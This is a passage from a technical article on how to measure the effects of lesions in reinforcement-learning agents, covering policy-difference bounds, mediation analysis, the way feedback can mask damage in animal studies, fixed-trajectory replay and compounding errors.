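Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee to any pair of policies by replacing $\alpha$ with the largest value of $D(s)$ in any state. This is a severe standard for lesions, since a lesion that completely reverses the agent's choice in one obscure state already has the maximum value of 1. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, replaced the largest value with an average over the old policy's visits. With intact and lesioned policies in place of old and new ones, and with discounted rewards, their bound is

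$$\left| \Delta J - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_I},\, a \sim \pi_L}\left[A_{\pi_I}(s,a)\right] \right| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_I}}\left[D(s)\right].$$

Here $d_{\pi_I}$ is the intact agent's discounted state distribution, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute average advantage of the lesioned agent's actions in any state. The left side is the error from using the intact agent's state visits. Its bound grows with how often the lesion alters actions, how harmful the worst alterations are, and how far ahead rewards still count.

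For most lesions, the bound is nearly useless as a numerical guarantee. Take an agent whose return always lies between 0 and 1, a lesion that alters one decision in a hundred on average, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.5. The permitted error is 0.9 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$ in their own experiments, and noted that for discount factors close to 1 the penalty makes training steps very small. They and Schulman's group therefore imposed a trust region, which limits how far each update may move the policy, and used the bound mainly to justify it. Training methods for language models still draw on this theory, as in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026). But a researcher who lesions an agent has no such limit on how far the policy moves, and often chooses a large lesion because its effect is visible.

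The error can also go the other way. For example, a driving agent might always keep to the middle of the road until a lesion makes it drift and also destroys its ability to recover at the edge. The intact agent's recordings include no visits to the edge, so the estimate from intact visits leaves out the failed recoveries. Kakade and Langford describe a "measure mismatch" of this kind in training, where advantages can be small on average over the states one policy visits but large over the states another visits. They addressed it by letting the agent restart from a wider range of states than it would reach by itself.

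### Two exact divisions of the same loss

The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can also swap their roles. Score the intact agent's actions by the lesioned agent's advantages, over the states that the intact agent visits:

$$J(\pi_I) - J(\pi_L) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s_t \sim d_{\pi_I}^t,\; a_t \sim \pi_I}\left[ A_{\pi_L}(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

This version does use the intact agent's visits, and it is exact because the values now come from the lesioned agent. Achiam and colleagues note the same equality but do not use it, because in training they would have to compute values for every candidate policy. A lesion study usually has only two policies, so this computation is much less of an obstacle.

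For the double lesion, the lesioned agent's value is 0.20 at the door and 0.04 at the junction. At the junction, the intact agent's better turning raises the chance of success from 0.04 to $0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$, a difference of 0.15. At the door, its greater success at opening the door adds $0.95 \times (0.90 - 0.20) = 0.665$. The two contributions sum to 0.815, which matches the lesion's total effect.

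| Values from | Visits from | Junction | Door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact agent | Doubly lesioned agent | 0.675 | 0.14 | 0.815 |
| Doubly lesioned agent | Intact agent | 0.15 | 0.665 | 0.815 |
| Intact agent | Intact agent | 0.675 | 0.665 | 1.34 |

The junction accounts for 83% of the loss in the first row, and the door accounts for 82% in the second. A researcher who reported only one row could make either skill look like the one most impaired.

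Both rows are correct. The first row corresponds to damaging turning first, which lowers success from 0.855 to 0.18, and then opening, which lowers it to 0.04. The second corresponds to damaging opening first, which lowers success from 0.855 to 0.19, and then turning, which lowers it to 0.04. Whichever skill is damaged first accounts for most of the drop, because success requires both skills and damaging either one removes most of it. Of the total drop of 0.815, repairing only turning would recover 0.15, and repairing only opening would recover 0.14. Recovering the remaining 0.525 requires repairing both.

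In both rows, the lesion lowers the fixed-state probability of a correct turn by 0.75 and of opening a door by 0.70, whichever policy supplies the visits and values. These two numbers are better evidence about what a part of the network does than either division of the return. The divisions are more useful for claims about how much the lesion lowers the return, and a researcher who reports one should name the policy that supplied the values and the policy that supplied the visits. Reporting all four success rates (0.855, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.04) is better still, and a crossover test can supply them even when a single lesion damages both skills.

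### Why adding up is a weak check

The parts of an exact division sum to the total effect even when the values used to calculate them are badly wrong, so a correct sum doesn't show that the calculation is correct. This is because the intermediate values cancel in the proof of the lemma, whatever they are. Achiam and colleagues state the general identity, which allows any function of the state in place of the true value. If the function gives the correct average value at the start of the episode and zero at the end, the parts will sum to the correct total effect, however wrong the function is in between.

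Many agents come with a second network that estimates value. It learned to predict the return from the states the agent met during training. A lesioned agent may spend much of its time in other states, where the estimate could be far off without changing the calculated total effect.

The same thing happens when a researcher treats two different states as one. In the version of the example with easy and hard doors, lesion A sent the agent mostly to easy doors without changing its skill at opening either kind. The agent's success rate was 0.195, a loss of 0.66, all of which came from the junction. If the researcher gives every door the same value of 0.90, the junction appears to account for a loss of 0.675 and the door for a gain of 0.015. The total is still a loss of 0.66. The small gain comes from the easier mix of doors, not from any change in skill.

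An agent that receives only a picture may be unable to tell such doors apart, and then a researcher who sorts the data by observation will make the same mistake. *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (2023) derives the lemma for agents that act on observations. One step assumes that the mix of hidden states behind an observation does not depend on the policy. The paper notes that this assumption may fail in general, but it holds for the paper's classification tasks because predicting a label does not affect which example comes next.

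### States as mediators

Statisticians use mediation analysis to find out how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. If exercise lowers blood pressure partly through weight loss, for example, weight is a mediator. In a lesion experiment, the lesion is the treatment, the reward is the outcome, and the states the agent visits are the mediators. The lesion affects reward directly by changing the action in a given state, and indirectly by changing which states the agent reaches.

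*A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Dynamic Mediation Analysis* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2023) works out this kind of split for treatments that people receive repeatedly. Its data came from a study that sent phone notifications to medical interns to improve their mood. A notification may affect an intern's mood the same day, and it may also change how much the intern sleeps or exercises, which affects mood on later days.

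Their method uses a hybrid policy that switches at step $t$. In terms of lesions, let the lesioned network choose every action before step $t$ and let the intact network choose the action at step $t$. Writing $L$, $I$ and $LI$ for the lesioned, intact and hybrid agents, the effect on the reward at step $t$ is

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{L}[r_t] - \mathbb{E}^{LI}[r_t]}_{\text{immediate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{LI}[r_t] - \mathbb{E}^{I}[r_t]}_{\text{delayed}}.$$

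In the immediate part, both agents have the same history and differ only in the present action. In the delayed part, both choose the present action in the same way but have reached different states. Ge and colleagues divide each part again by whether the effect passes through a same-day mediator such as exercise. The first division is enough for most lesioned agents.

In the corridor, the only reward comes at the door, where lesion A has an immediate effect of zero and a delayed effect of −0.675. Lesion B has an immediate effect of −0.665 and a delayed effect of zero. For the double lesion, the effects are −0.14 and −0.675, the same as in the first division above. The two methods usually differ in longer episodes, because the lemma assigns a loss to the step where the agent made the mistake, while the method of Ge and colleagues assigns it to the step where the reward failed to arrive. If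 an agent drops a key at step 10 and finds a locked door at step 200, the lemma puts the loss at step 10, while the other method records a delayed effect at step 200. The lemma is therefore more useful for finding the faulty decision.

In the interns' data, the delayed effects were statistically significant and made up most of the total, while neither immediate effect was significant. An analysis restricted to same-day effects would have missed these delayed, indirect effects. The result shows that indirect effects can dominate in real data, but not how large they are in lesioned agents.

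The method assumes that the current state and action contain everything relevant about the past, that the choice of treatment doesn't depend on unrecorded causes of the outcome, and that the data include enough examples of each relevant action in each relevant state. An experimenter with a simulator can avoid relying on the second assumption by running the hybrid agent directly. The third is a serious problem for anyone who has only recordings of the intact agent, because those recordings may contain no examples of the states the lesion leads to.

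*Multivariate Dynamic Mediation Analysis under a Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2023) handles several connected mediators at once, such as sleep, activity and heart rate. It defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect, so the two sum to the total by definition. To estimate each mediator's contribution, it assumes random treatment and linear relationships, in which each variable adds a separate amount to the outcome. The corridor violates linearity because its success rate is the product of two probabilities. A purely additive model cannot represent the 0.525 that depends on both skills.

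### Later actions and later states

In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) divide the effect of changing a single action in a recorded episode into the part that comes through the agents' later actions and the part that comes through the environment. In one simulation, an AI system and a clinician treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. A different choice by the clinician at step 10 would have given an estimated 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of this improvement to how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterward, and 54.4% to the effect on the patient's state.

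A researcher could apply this to the first altered action after a lesion. Later actions, however, change because the agents face different situations, and they would change even if every policy stayed the same. The part of the lesion's effect that comes through these later actions is therefore not a fixed-state effect.

The effects through actions and through states need not add up to the total effect when each is measured by holding the other fixed. Suppose an agent turned the wrong way, reached a blank wall and waited there. If it had turned correctly, it would have reached a door and pushed it open. If opening the door counts as 1 and failing to open it counts as 0, the total effect of the correct turn is 1. If the agent makes the wrong turn but pushes, as it would have done at the door, it pushes against the wall and fails, so the effect through later actions is 0. If it makes the correct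 turn but waits, as it did at the wall, the door stays closed, so the effect through the state is also 0.

Triantafyllou and colleagues solve this by measuring the second part in reverse. They start from the successful version, undo the turn's influence on the state while keeping the later push, and measure how much is lost, which here is 1. The parts now add up, and the method attributes the whole effect to the environment. But a researcher could equally start from the successful version and undo the push instead, which would attribute the whole effect to the later actions. The order matters here for the same reason as in the corridor.

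This analysis also needs a strong assumption about chance, because it concerns what would have happened in the same episode after a different action, and probabilities alone don't determine that. The paper assumes that the sources of randomness are independent and that they satisfy noise monotonicity, which means that, in any circumstances, a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked result. With a simulator, a researcher can instead reuse the actual random numbers, but the answer then depends on how the simulator's programmer happened to use them.

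When several agents share responsibility, their separate contributions may not add up to the total effect through later actions. Across 8,728 alternative actions in the sepsis simulation, the sum of the clinician's and the AI system's contributions differed from their combined effect by up to 95%. The researchers therefore used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which participants can be added. For the double lesion in the corridor, this method assigns 0.4125 to the junction skill and 0.4025 to the door skill. These shares add up to the double lesion's total effect and treat the two skills alike, but no single lesion or repair in the example changes the success rate by either amount.

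## How feedback can hide a lesion

The corridor agent cannot go back after a wrong turn, so its mistakes directly lower its success rate. Many other agents can correct theirs. When a driving agent drifts to the left, it sees the lane markings shift and steers back to the right. If a lesion weakens its steering, the car drifts a little further before coming back, but it may still finish every trip without leaving the road. In this effect, called masking, feedback corrects the errors a lesion causes, so behaviour looks nearly normal.

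### The simplest control loop

Suppose an agent has to keep an output $y$, such as the position of a car, close to a target $r$, such as the centre of a lane. It observes the error $e = r - y$ and responds in proportion to it, so that $y = Le$. The number $L$ is the loop gain, which measures how strongly the output responds to a given error after the signal has passed through both the agent and the environment. Substituting one equation into the other gives

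$$y = \frac{L}{1+L}\, r, \qquad e = \frac{1}{1+L}\, r.$$

Now let a lesion halve the loop gain from 20 to 10.

| Quantity | Intact, $L = 20$ | Lesioned, $L = 10$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, as a fraction of the target | 0.952 | 0.909 | −4.5% |
| Remaining error, as a fraction of the target | 0.048 | 0.091 | +91% |
| Output when the experimenter fixes the error at 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.5 | −50% |

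The lesioned agent responds half as strongly to any given error. But the weaker response lets the error grow, and the larger error produces a stronger response, until the output is almost back to where it was. In the last row, the experimenter opens the loop, for example by replaying recorded observations, so the error can't grow and the whole loss is visible.

Whether the damage shows in the score depends on what the score measures. The number of trips on which the car stays in its lane may not change, but a penalty on the square of the error rises to 3.6 times its former value. Recording the agent's steering commands would not help much, because a car that moves almost normally must be getting almost normal commands. The damage lies in the relation between error and command, since the agent now needs nearly twice the error to produce almost the same command.

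A normal score after a lesion does not show that the silenced part is unused, because feedback can mask the damage. Redundancy can also produce a normal score, but the network's response to a fixed error distinguishes the two cases. The response is weaker if feedback is masking the damage, and normal if a backup fully replaces the silenced part.

Masking also requires a high loop gain before the lesion. For small lesions, the percentage loss in output is about $1/(1+L)$ times the percentage loss in loop gain, or about a twentieth at $L = 20$. If $L$ is only 1, halving it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.333 of the target, a loss of one third. If a lesion stops the agent from seeing the lane markings at all, $L$ falls to zero and feedback can't mask the damage.

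### Where masking fails

Feedback that arrives late can make an error worse. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the centre of the lane at step $t$, and suppose the agent corrects a fraction $k$ of the distance it observed $d$ steps earlier:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-d}.$$

With $k = 0.4$ and a delay of three steps, the car settles back to the centre. With a delay of four steps, it swings further to each side every time, because the corrections keep arriving after the car has crossed the centre. A lesion that adds a single step of delay could therefore cause a crash. But if the delay was four steps to begin with, a lesion that halves $k$ to 0.2 stops the swings, so the damage would look like an improvement.

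Masking also fails when the agent reaches the limit of what its actions can do. Suppose a lesion prevents the agent from using more than half the steering range. It can still hold the lane in a light crosswind that requires 30% of the range, but not in a strong one that requires 60%, so a test in calm weather would miss the damage.

An agent may detect a mistake that it cannot undo, such as driving over a cliff or deleting the only copy of a file. Feedback is therefore more likely to mask a lesion in tasks that allow repeated correction, such as balancing and tracking, than in tasks where one wrong choice ends the episode.

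In some experiments on flies, an easy test barely reveals a loss. Ejaz, Krapp and Tanaka (2013), in *Closed-loop response properties of a visual interneuron involved in fly optomotor control*, describe an earlier study in which researchers covered one eye of each fly and watched the flies turn. The flies slightly preferred turning toward the open eye, but it was hard to tell from their turns that they had lost half their vision. Redundancy between the eyes may explain some of this. According to *Figure–ground discrimination behavior in Drosophila. II. Visual influences on head movement behavior*, fixing a fruit fly's head in place does not severely impair its tracking of a small figure, but does impair it when the background is also moving.

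### Swapped controllers in knifefish

The glass knifefish, a weakly electric fish, hides in a refuge and swims back and forth to stay inside when the refuge moves. In *Variability in locomotor dynamics reveals the critical role of feedback in task control*, Uyanik, Sefati and colleagues (2020) used this behaviour to ask how closely a fish's nervous system has to match its body. They filmed three fish tracking a plastic tube that moved back and forth by a millimetre at three frequencies between 0.55 and 2.05 Hz.

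A knifefish propels itself with a long ribbon fin. One wave runs along the fin from the front and another from the back, and the fish changes its thrust by shifting the point where they meet. The researchers used this meeting point as a stand-in for the nervous system's command to the body. From the command and the resulting movement, they fitted a model of each fish's body, called the plant, $P$. They then worked out the controller $C$, the rule that turns tracking error into commands, from the closed-loop formula

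$$G = \frac{PC}{1+PC},$$

where $G$ is the fish's measured tracking response. This is the formula for masking again, with $PC$ as the loop gain, except that the gain and timing now vary with frequency.

The parameters of the fish's bodies differed about twofold, but those of their tracking differed by only 15–20%. Each controller might have been finely tuned to its own body, or feedback might have been compensating for the differences. To find out, Uyanik and colleagues gave each simulated body the controllers of the other two fish, which made six mismatched pairs. In closed loop, these pairs varied less than the real fish's behaviour did. When the researchers removed the feedback from the model and compared the products $PC$ directly, the pairs varied far more below about 1 Hz than the real fish did.

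Above 1 Hz, however, removing feedback slightly reduced the variation. Uyanik and colleagues explain that as the frequency rises, delay shifts a correction by a larger part of a cycle. When the shift nears half a cycle, the correction pushes in the same direction as the error, and the loop can become unstable unless its gain is small at that frequency. The fish's body helps keep the gain small because it responds only weakly to fast commands.

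The researchers swapped the controllers only in a model, and they calculated the controllers from behaviour instead of recording them. All three controllers came from healthy fish. The result is good evidence that feedback can compensate for differences of this size at low frequencies, but we can infer little from it about a fish whose controller has lost a part.

### Changing the feedback to swimming zebrafish

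Larval zebrafish swim along with a moving visual scene, which helps them hold their place in a current. Markov, Petrucco and colleagues (2021), in *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control*, held larvae by the head above a pattern of moving stripes. They estimated each larva's intended speed from its tail movements and moved the stripes as if it were really swimming. This let them change the consequences of swimming without touching the fish. In some bouts of swimming, the stripes moved too little, too much or too late. In others, they did not respond to the fish's swimming at all, which opened the loop.

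When the visual feedback was weak or late, the larvae swam for longer, as expected if they were using it to correct errors. Their tail movements changed only about 220 ms after the feedback did. A typical bout lasts around 350 ms, so feedback from a bout cannot correct its first 220 ms. A fault in that period could show up in the tail movements even if later swimming made up for it.

The researchers then destroyed the larvae's Purkinje cells, the output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. The cerebellum is a brain region involved in coordinating and learning movements. The larvae still swam with the stripes, and they still lengthened their bouts when the feedback was late, even more than control fish did. On an ordinary swimming test, the cells might seem unnecessary.

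Markov and colleagues concluded that Purkinje cells matter for long-term adaptation. Over 210 trials with feedback delayed by 225 ms, control larvae partly stopped overreacting to the delay ($p = 0.046$), while larvae without working Purkinje cells showed no significant change ($p = 0.61$). The difference between the two groups was not itself significant ($p = 0.35$), which weakens this comparison. The tail beats in the first 220 ms of a bout provide better evidence. They grew stronger over the experiment, but significantly less so in the larvae with damaged cells ($p = 0.007$).

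A short test misses the loss because it does not require long-term adaptation, as with the agent that never enters a dead end. This is not quite masking by the control loop.

### Opening the loop changes behaviour too

An open-loop test can expose damage that feedback hides, but opening the loop may change how even a healthy animal behaves. Heisenberg and Wolf (1988), in *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*, studied fruit flies in a flight simulator, where a fly could move the scene by trying to turn. The flies responded more weakly to motion in open loop than in closed loop, and took less than 100 ms to distinguish motion they had caused from other motion. Heisenberg and Wolf concluded that flies process the two kinds of motion differently.

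*Reconciling Open- and Closed-Loop Experiments in Sensorimotor Control of Drosophila*, by Roth, Reiser and Cowan, offers a simpler explanation. It reports that open-loop and closed-loop responses were comparable when the stimulus moved quickly, and that a single controller could reproduce both this similarity and the earlier difference at low frequencies. The controller responds to the present error, its rate of change and a running total of past errors, with a limit on the total. In closed loop, the fly's turns keep the error small, so the total stays in its usual range. In open loop, the fly's turns don't reduce the error, so a small bias can push the total to values it would rarely reach in flight. The same controller then behaves differently because its internal state has changed. This is a short conference abstract about a candidate model, so it shows only that the results can be explained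 without a second controller; flies may still have one.

An experimenter can also open one loop and leave another closed. Cellini and Mongeau (2022), in *Nested mechanosensory feedback actively damps visually guided head movements in Drosophila*, compared ten flies that could rotate their bodies with nine whose bodies were fixed in place. Both groups could move their heads to follow a swaying scene. The free flies rarely moved their heads more than 5° from the centre, while the fixed flies regularly went beyond 10° and often hit the neck joint's limit of about 15°. The neck and the part of the brain that controls it were undamaged in both groups. The fixed flies moved their heads more because their bodies could not turn to reduce the motion that their eyes saw.

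Cellini and Mongeau tested how much of the difference came from vision by subtracting the free flies' average body movement from the scene they showed to four fixed flies. The fixed flies then responded less at low frequencies, as the free flies had, but their head movements were still larger overall than the free flies'. Cellini and Mongeau attribute the remaining difference to sensors that detect the body's rotation and normally damp head movement.

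Some measurements stay similar when the loop closes. Ejaz and colleagues recorded from the H1 cell, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly, and used its firing to steer a small robot whose cameras supplied the images shown to the fly. The cell's responses varied more than in earlier open-loop experiments, probably because the robot's uneven performance kept changing the range of speeds in those images. But the main properties of the response were similar. For example, the cell still adjusted its sensitivity based on the spread of recent speeds.

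### Neural activity that points the wrong way

Feedback can mislead researchers who study neural activity as well as those who study behaviour. When a monkey turns its head, a reflex rotates its eyes the opposite way to keep the image steady. Training the monkey with a scene that moves against the head turn can strengthen this reflex. Purkinje cells in this circuit inhibit brainstem neurons that drive the eyes. After training, these cells respond less than before to a head turn in the dark, but more than before when the monkey has to cancel the reflex by watching a target that moves with its head.

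The question is whether training weakens or strengthens the signals about head movement that reach the Purkinje cells. The rise in activity during cancellation seemed to show strengthening. Researchers reasoned that the cells must be receiving little feedback about eye movement, since the eyes barely moved, and that the head signals must therefore have caused the rise.

In *Interactions between circuit architecture and plasticity in a closed-loop cerebellar system*, Payne, Raymond and Goldman (2024) tested this reasoning with a series of models fitted to data from monkeys. The models differed in how strongly a copy of the eye-movement command fed back to the Purkinje cells, with gains from 0 to 1. All of them reproduced the trained reflex, but training had weakened the head signal to the Purkinje cells in models with a feedback gain below about 0.4 and strengthened it in models with a higher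 gain.

The reason is visible in their equation for a head turn in the dark. In simplified notation,

$$\Delta P = \Delta k\,H + f\,\Delta E,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the change in the cells' response, $\Delta k$ the change in the strength of the head signal, $H$ the speed of the head, $f$ the strength of the feedback and $\Delta E$ the change in eye velocity. The eyes move faster in the opposite direction after training, so $\Delta E$ is negative. Take made-up values of $H = 1$, $\Delta P = -2$ and $\Delta E = -5$. Without feedback, $\Delta k$ must be −2. With $f = 0.4$ it is 0, and with $f = 1$ it is +3. The same drop in activity implies a weaker signal, an unchanged one or a stronger one, depending on the feedback.

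The model without this internal feedback also explains the rise during cancellation. Training has made the reflex stronger, partly through changes in the brainstem, so holding the eyes still takes more inhibition. Visual feedback supplies this inhibition by driving the Purkinje cells harder, which outweighs their weaker head signal.

Payne and colleagues favour weak internal feedback, partly because brief electrical stimulation of the cells in an earlier experiment produced eye movements that died away quickly. Strong feedback would have prolonged them. One reviewer objected that gains up to at least 0.6 also seemed to fit that experiment, a range that would include models on both sides of the switch. Payne and colleagues replied that their strongest evidence was that only models with weak feedback agree with other experiments in which movement errors weaken the inputs to Purkinje cells.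 The general lesson about feedback, which the reviewer traced to 1981 work on the same reflex, holds whichever gain is right, because the direction of the change cannot be determined from the activity alone.

### Closing the loop without any damage

In the monkeys, learning had changed the circuit. Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018), in *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, show that neural activity can change when nothing in the brain has changed except whether its output affects its input. Their simplest model represents the activity of a brain by one number, $B$, which decays over time and receives random internal noise $\xi$:

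$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -\frac{B}{\tau} + wB + \xi.$$

Here $\tau$ sets how slowly activity decays, and $wB$ is the feedback through the environment, which is absent in open loop. If $w$ is negative, feedback opposes each random rise or fall in activity, and the variance of $B$ is the open-loop variance divided by $1 - w\tau$. With their values of $\tau = 1.05$ and $w = -0.5$, closing the loop reduces the variance to 66% of its open-loop value.

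They then considered recording the feedback from a closed-loop run and playing it back to the same brain. The brain receives exactly the same input as before, but the variance is now 107% of the open-loop value. In the original run, the input opposed the noise. The noise is different during the replay, so the old input adds to the disturbance.

Buckley and Toyoizumi checked the prediction against existing recordings from zebrafish larvae. The larvae were paralysed, but signals from their motor nerves controlled a moving pattern, and each fish later saw a replay of the pattern it had produced. Slow fluctuations in neural activity were smaller in closed loop than during replay, though the difference was only just significant ($p = 0.046$), and neurons were less correlated with one another ($p = 0.005$). More persuasively, their estimate of the feedback for each neuron helped predict how much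 closing the loop would quiet it (a correlation of 0.39).

Mechanisms inside the brain, as well as feedback, quiet neurons during movement. In rodents, activity in the brain area that receives signals from the whiskers becomes less synchronised when the animal starts to move them, even after researchers cut the nerve that carries those signals. Buckley and Toyoizumi found that the change came later once the nerve was cut, which suggests that feedback contributes to it.

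A difference between activations recorded on two trajectories is therefore poor evidence that the networks differ. Suppose a lesion in the path from activity to action halves the feedback in the simple model, changing $w$ from −0.5 to −0.25. The variance of $B$ rises by 21%, although $B$ responds to any given input exactly as before. The effect of replay depends on internal noise, since a frozen artificial network without noise would produce identical activations from identical inputs and memory. But even without noise, the untouched units of a lesioned agent receive different input in closed loop, as in the Pong example.

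## Fixed-trajectory replay

Fixed-trajectory replay gives the intact and lesioned networks the same input. The researcher records an episode, feeds the recorded observations to both networks, and compares the actions they choose. Neither network's choices are sent to the environment, so an altered action cannot change the next observation.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run an agent and save everything its network receives at each step, along with its memory, action probabilities and chosen action.
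2. Feed the saved inputs to the intact network in order. If the intact agent made the recording, check that the network reproduces the saved probabilities.
3. Feed the same inputs to the lesioned network.
4. Compare the two networks' action probabilities, chosen actions and internal activity at every step.

The check in step 2 takes little effort and catches setup mistakes, such as scaling the images differently from the original run. If a network takes its own previous action as an input, the researcher has to supply the recorded action at every step, even where the lesioned network would have chosen a different one. For a language-model agent, this means keeping the recorded agent's words and tool results throughout the transcript.

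Internal activity is easier to interpret in replay than in ordinary play because the network receives the same frames with and without the lesion. A lesion in the third layer of the Pong network therefore can't change the activity of a first-layer unit, and any change in later layers must have come through the network's own connections.

### Whose episodes to record

Replaying recordings of the intact agent shows what a lesion changes in the situations the agent normally meets, and the researcher can reuse the recordings for every lesion. But replay would show no change in the earlier example of an agent that lost only its ability to back out of dead ends, because the intact agent's recordings contain no dead ends.

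Recordings of the lesioned agent include situations it reached because of the lesion. Suppose a lesioned agent spends 300 steps pushing against a wall. If the intact network, given the same observations and memory, would also push against the wall, the lesion explains how the agent got there but not why it stays. If the intact network would turn around, the lesion has also damaged the agent's ability to get free.

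It is best to use both sets of episodes and report their results separately. If a lesion alters 1% of decisions in the intact agent's episodes but 30% in the lesioned agent's, it mostly affects decisions in situations that the intact agent rarely meets. A pooled average would hide this difference and would depend on how many episodes of each kind the researcher happened to record.

### Measuring the difference

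Researchers can compare action probabilities with $D(s)$, the total variation distance defined earlier, or with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(s) = \sum_a \pi_I(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi_I(a \mid s)}{\pi_L(a \mid s)}.$$

This is zero when the two networks give the same probabilities, and infinite if the lesioned network gives no chance at all to an action that the intact one sometimes takes. A simpler measure is disagreement, the share of steps on which the networks' most probable actions differ. These measures can rank the same two changes in opposite orders, as in this example with two possible actions:

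| State | Intact probability of left | Lesioned probability of left | KL | $D(s)$ | Most probable action changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Second | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.44 | No |

If the agent always takes its most probable action, only the change in the first state affects its behaviour. If it samples actions from its probabilities, the change in the second state is worse, because the agent now turns right there 45% of the time instead of 1%. The measure should therefore match how the agent picks actions when it runs.

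None of these measures takes account of what the action leads to. If left and right lead to the same place in the first state, the change there is harmless. If turning right in the second state costs 50 points, the change costs 22 points on average. Advantage-weighted disagreement includes these consequences:

$$w(s) = \sum_a \delta(a \mid s)\, Q_{\pi_I}(s,a).$$

If the action values are accurate, summing $w(s)$ over the lesioned agent's own episodes gives the total effect, by the performance difference lemma.

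An average can also hide where the disagreements occur. A disagreement rate of 1% might come from occasional slips anywhere in the episode, or from a wrong choice at every junction. Plotting disagreement by step or by type of situation will usually distinguish the two.

### What to do with memory

If an agent has recurrent memory, the researcher has to decide what memory the lesioned network receives at each step. Write $m_t^I$ for the intact network's memory before step $t$. In replay with recomputed memory, the lesioned network starts with the same memory as the intact one and then updates it by its own damaged rule, $g_L$:

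$$m_{t+1}^L = g_L(o_t, m_t^L).$$

In replay with copied memory, the researcher overwrites the lesioned network's memory with $m_t^I$ before every step.

The fixed-state effect requires the same state and the same memory, so only copied memory gives it. If the network recomputes its memory instead, the observations are the same but errors in memory can accumulate. The researcher has then opened the loop through the environment but left the loop inside the network closed.

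Comparing replay with recomputed memory to replay with copied memory can show whether a lesion damaged the agent's ability to store information or to use it. Suppose an agent sees a cue at step 10 that tells it which way to turn at step 50. If a lesion prevents it from storing the cue, it turns the wrong way with recomputed memory and the right way with copied memory. If a lesion prevents it only from using the cue, it turns the wrong way in both. With copied memory, the researcher should also compare what the intact and lesioned networks write into memory, because a storage failure at step 10 may not change any action at that step.

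If the silenced units are part of the memory, copying restores their activity, so the researcher has to silence them again each time. Similarly, transformers often save time by reusing intermediate results from earlier parts of the text, so the lesioned network will use undamaged results unless the researcher recomputes them.

### How small differences grow

If replay on the intact agent's episodes finds that a lesion alters one decision in a hundred, the resulting drop in the agent's performance can still be far from 1%. Research on imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions, shows why.

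Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes can compound because the learner's actions influence the states on which it has to act next. With the intact agent as the expert and the lesioned agent as the learner, their result is

$$J(\pi_I) - J(\pi_L) \le \epsilon T^2,$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the lesioned agent chooses differently, averaged over the states that the intact agent visits. The result assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and that the intact agent always makes the same choice in the same state.

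*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short argument for the square. Suppose the agent earns nothing more after its first mistake. It makes that mistake at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1).$$

A longer episode gives the agent more chances to make the mistake and more to lose when it does. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the numbers are:

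| Steps in episode | Altered decisions expected in replay | Steps lost in closed loop | Upper limit, $\epsilon T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

Making the episode ten times longer increases the loss about seventyfold.

An agent can also perform much worse without failing permanently. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a task with two possible outputs, where a mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake cancels it. With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the program averages one mistake if it always receives the correct previous output, as in replay, and about 29 if it receives its own.

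These examples are close to the worst case. The inequality gives only an upper limit on the loss, and in many tasks the actual loss is smaller. The limit is also weak for lesions. The agent can never lose more than $T$, so for an episode of 1,000 steps the limit is informative only if the lesion alters fewer than one decision in a thousand. Even if each step were an independent test, the researcher would need about 3,000 steps without an altered decision to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

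A recording of the lesioned agent can give a better guarantee. Let $\epsilon_L$ be the rate of altered decisions in the lesioned agent's own episodes, and let $u$ be the largest loss that any one altered action can cause if the intact agent then takes over. Ross and colleagues show that the total loss is at most $u\,\epsilon_L T$. Suppose the lesion alters 2% of decisions over 1,000 steps, and the intact agent could always recover from a wrong action with a loss of no more than 3. The lesioned agent then loses at most 60. But if some mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the episode length.

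Ross and colleagues used this idea in a training method called DAgger, which runs the learner, records the states it reaches, and adds the expert's choices in those states to the training data. Replaying a lesioned agent's episodes to the intact network similarly lets researchers compare the two networks' choices in the same states, without any training.

### Situations missing from the recording

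Replay on the intact agent's episodes underweights rare but very important decisions. If a lesion alters only the choice that decides whether the game continues, and that choice comes up once in 2,000 steps, the lesioned and intact agents disagree on 0.05% of steps, even though the lesioned agent may lose every game. Running the lesioned agent in closed loop would reveal this quickly, at its first altered action.

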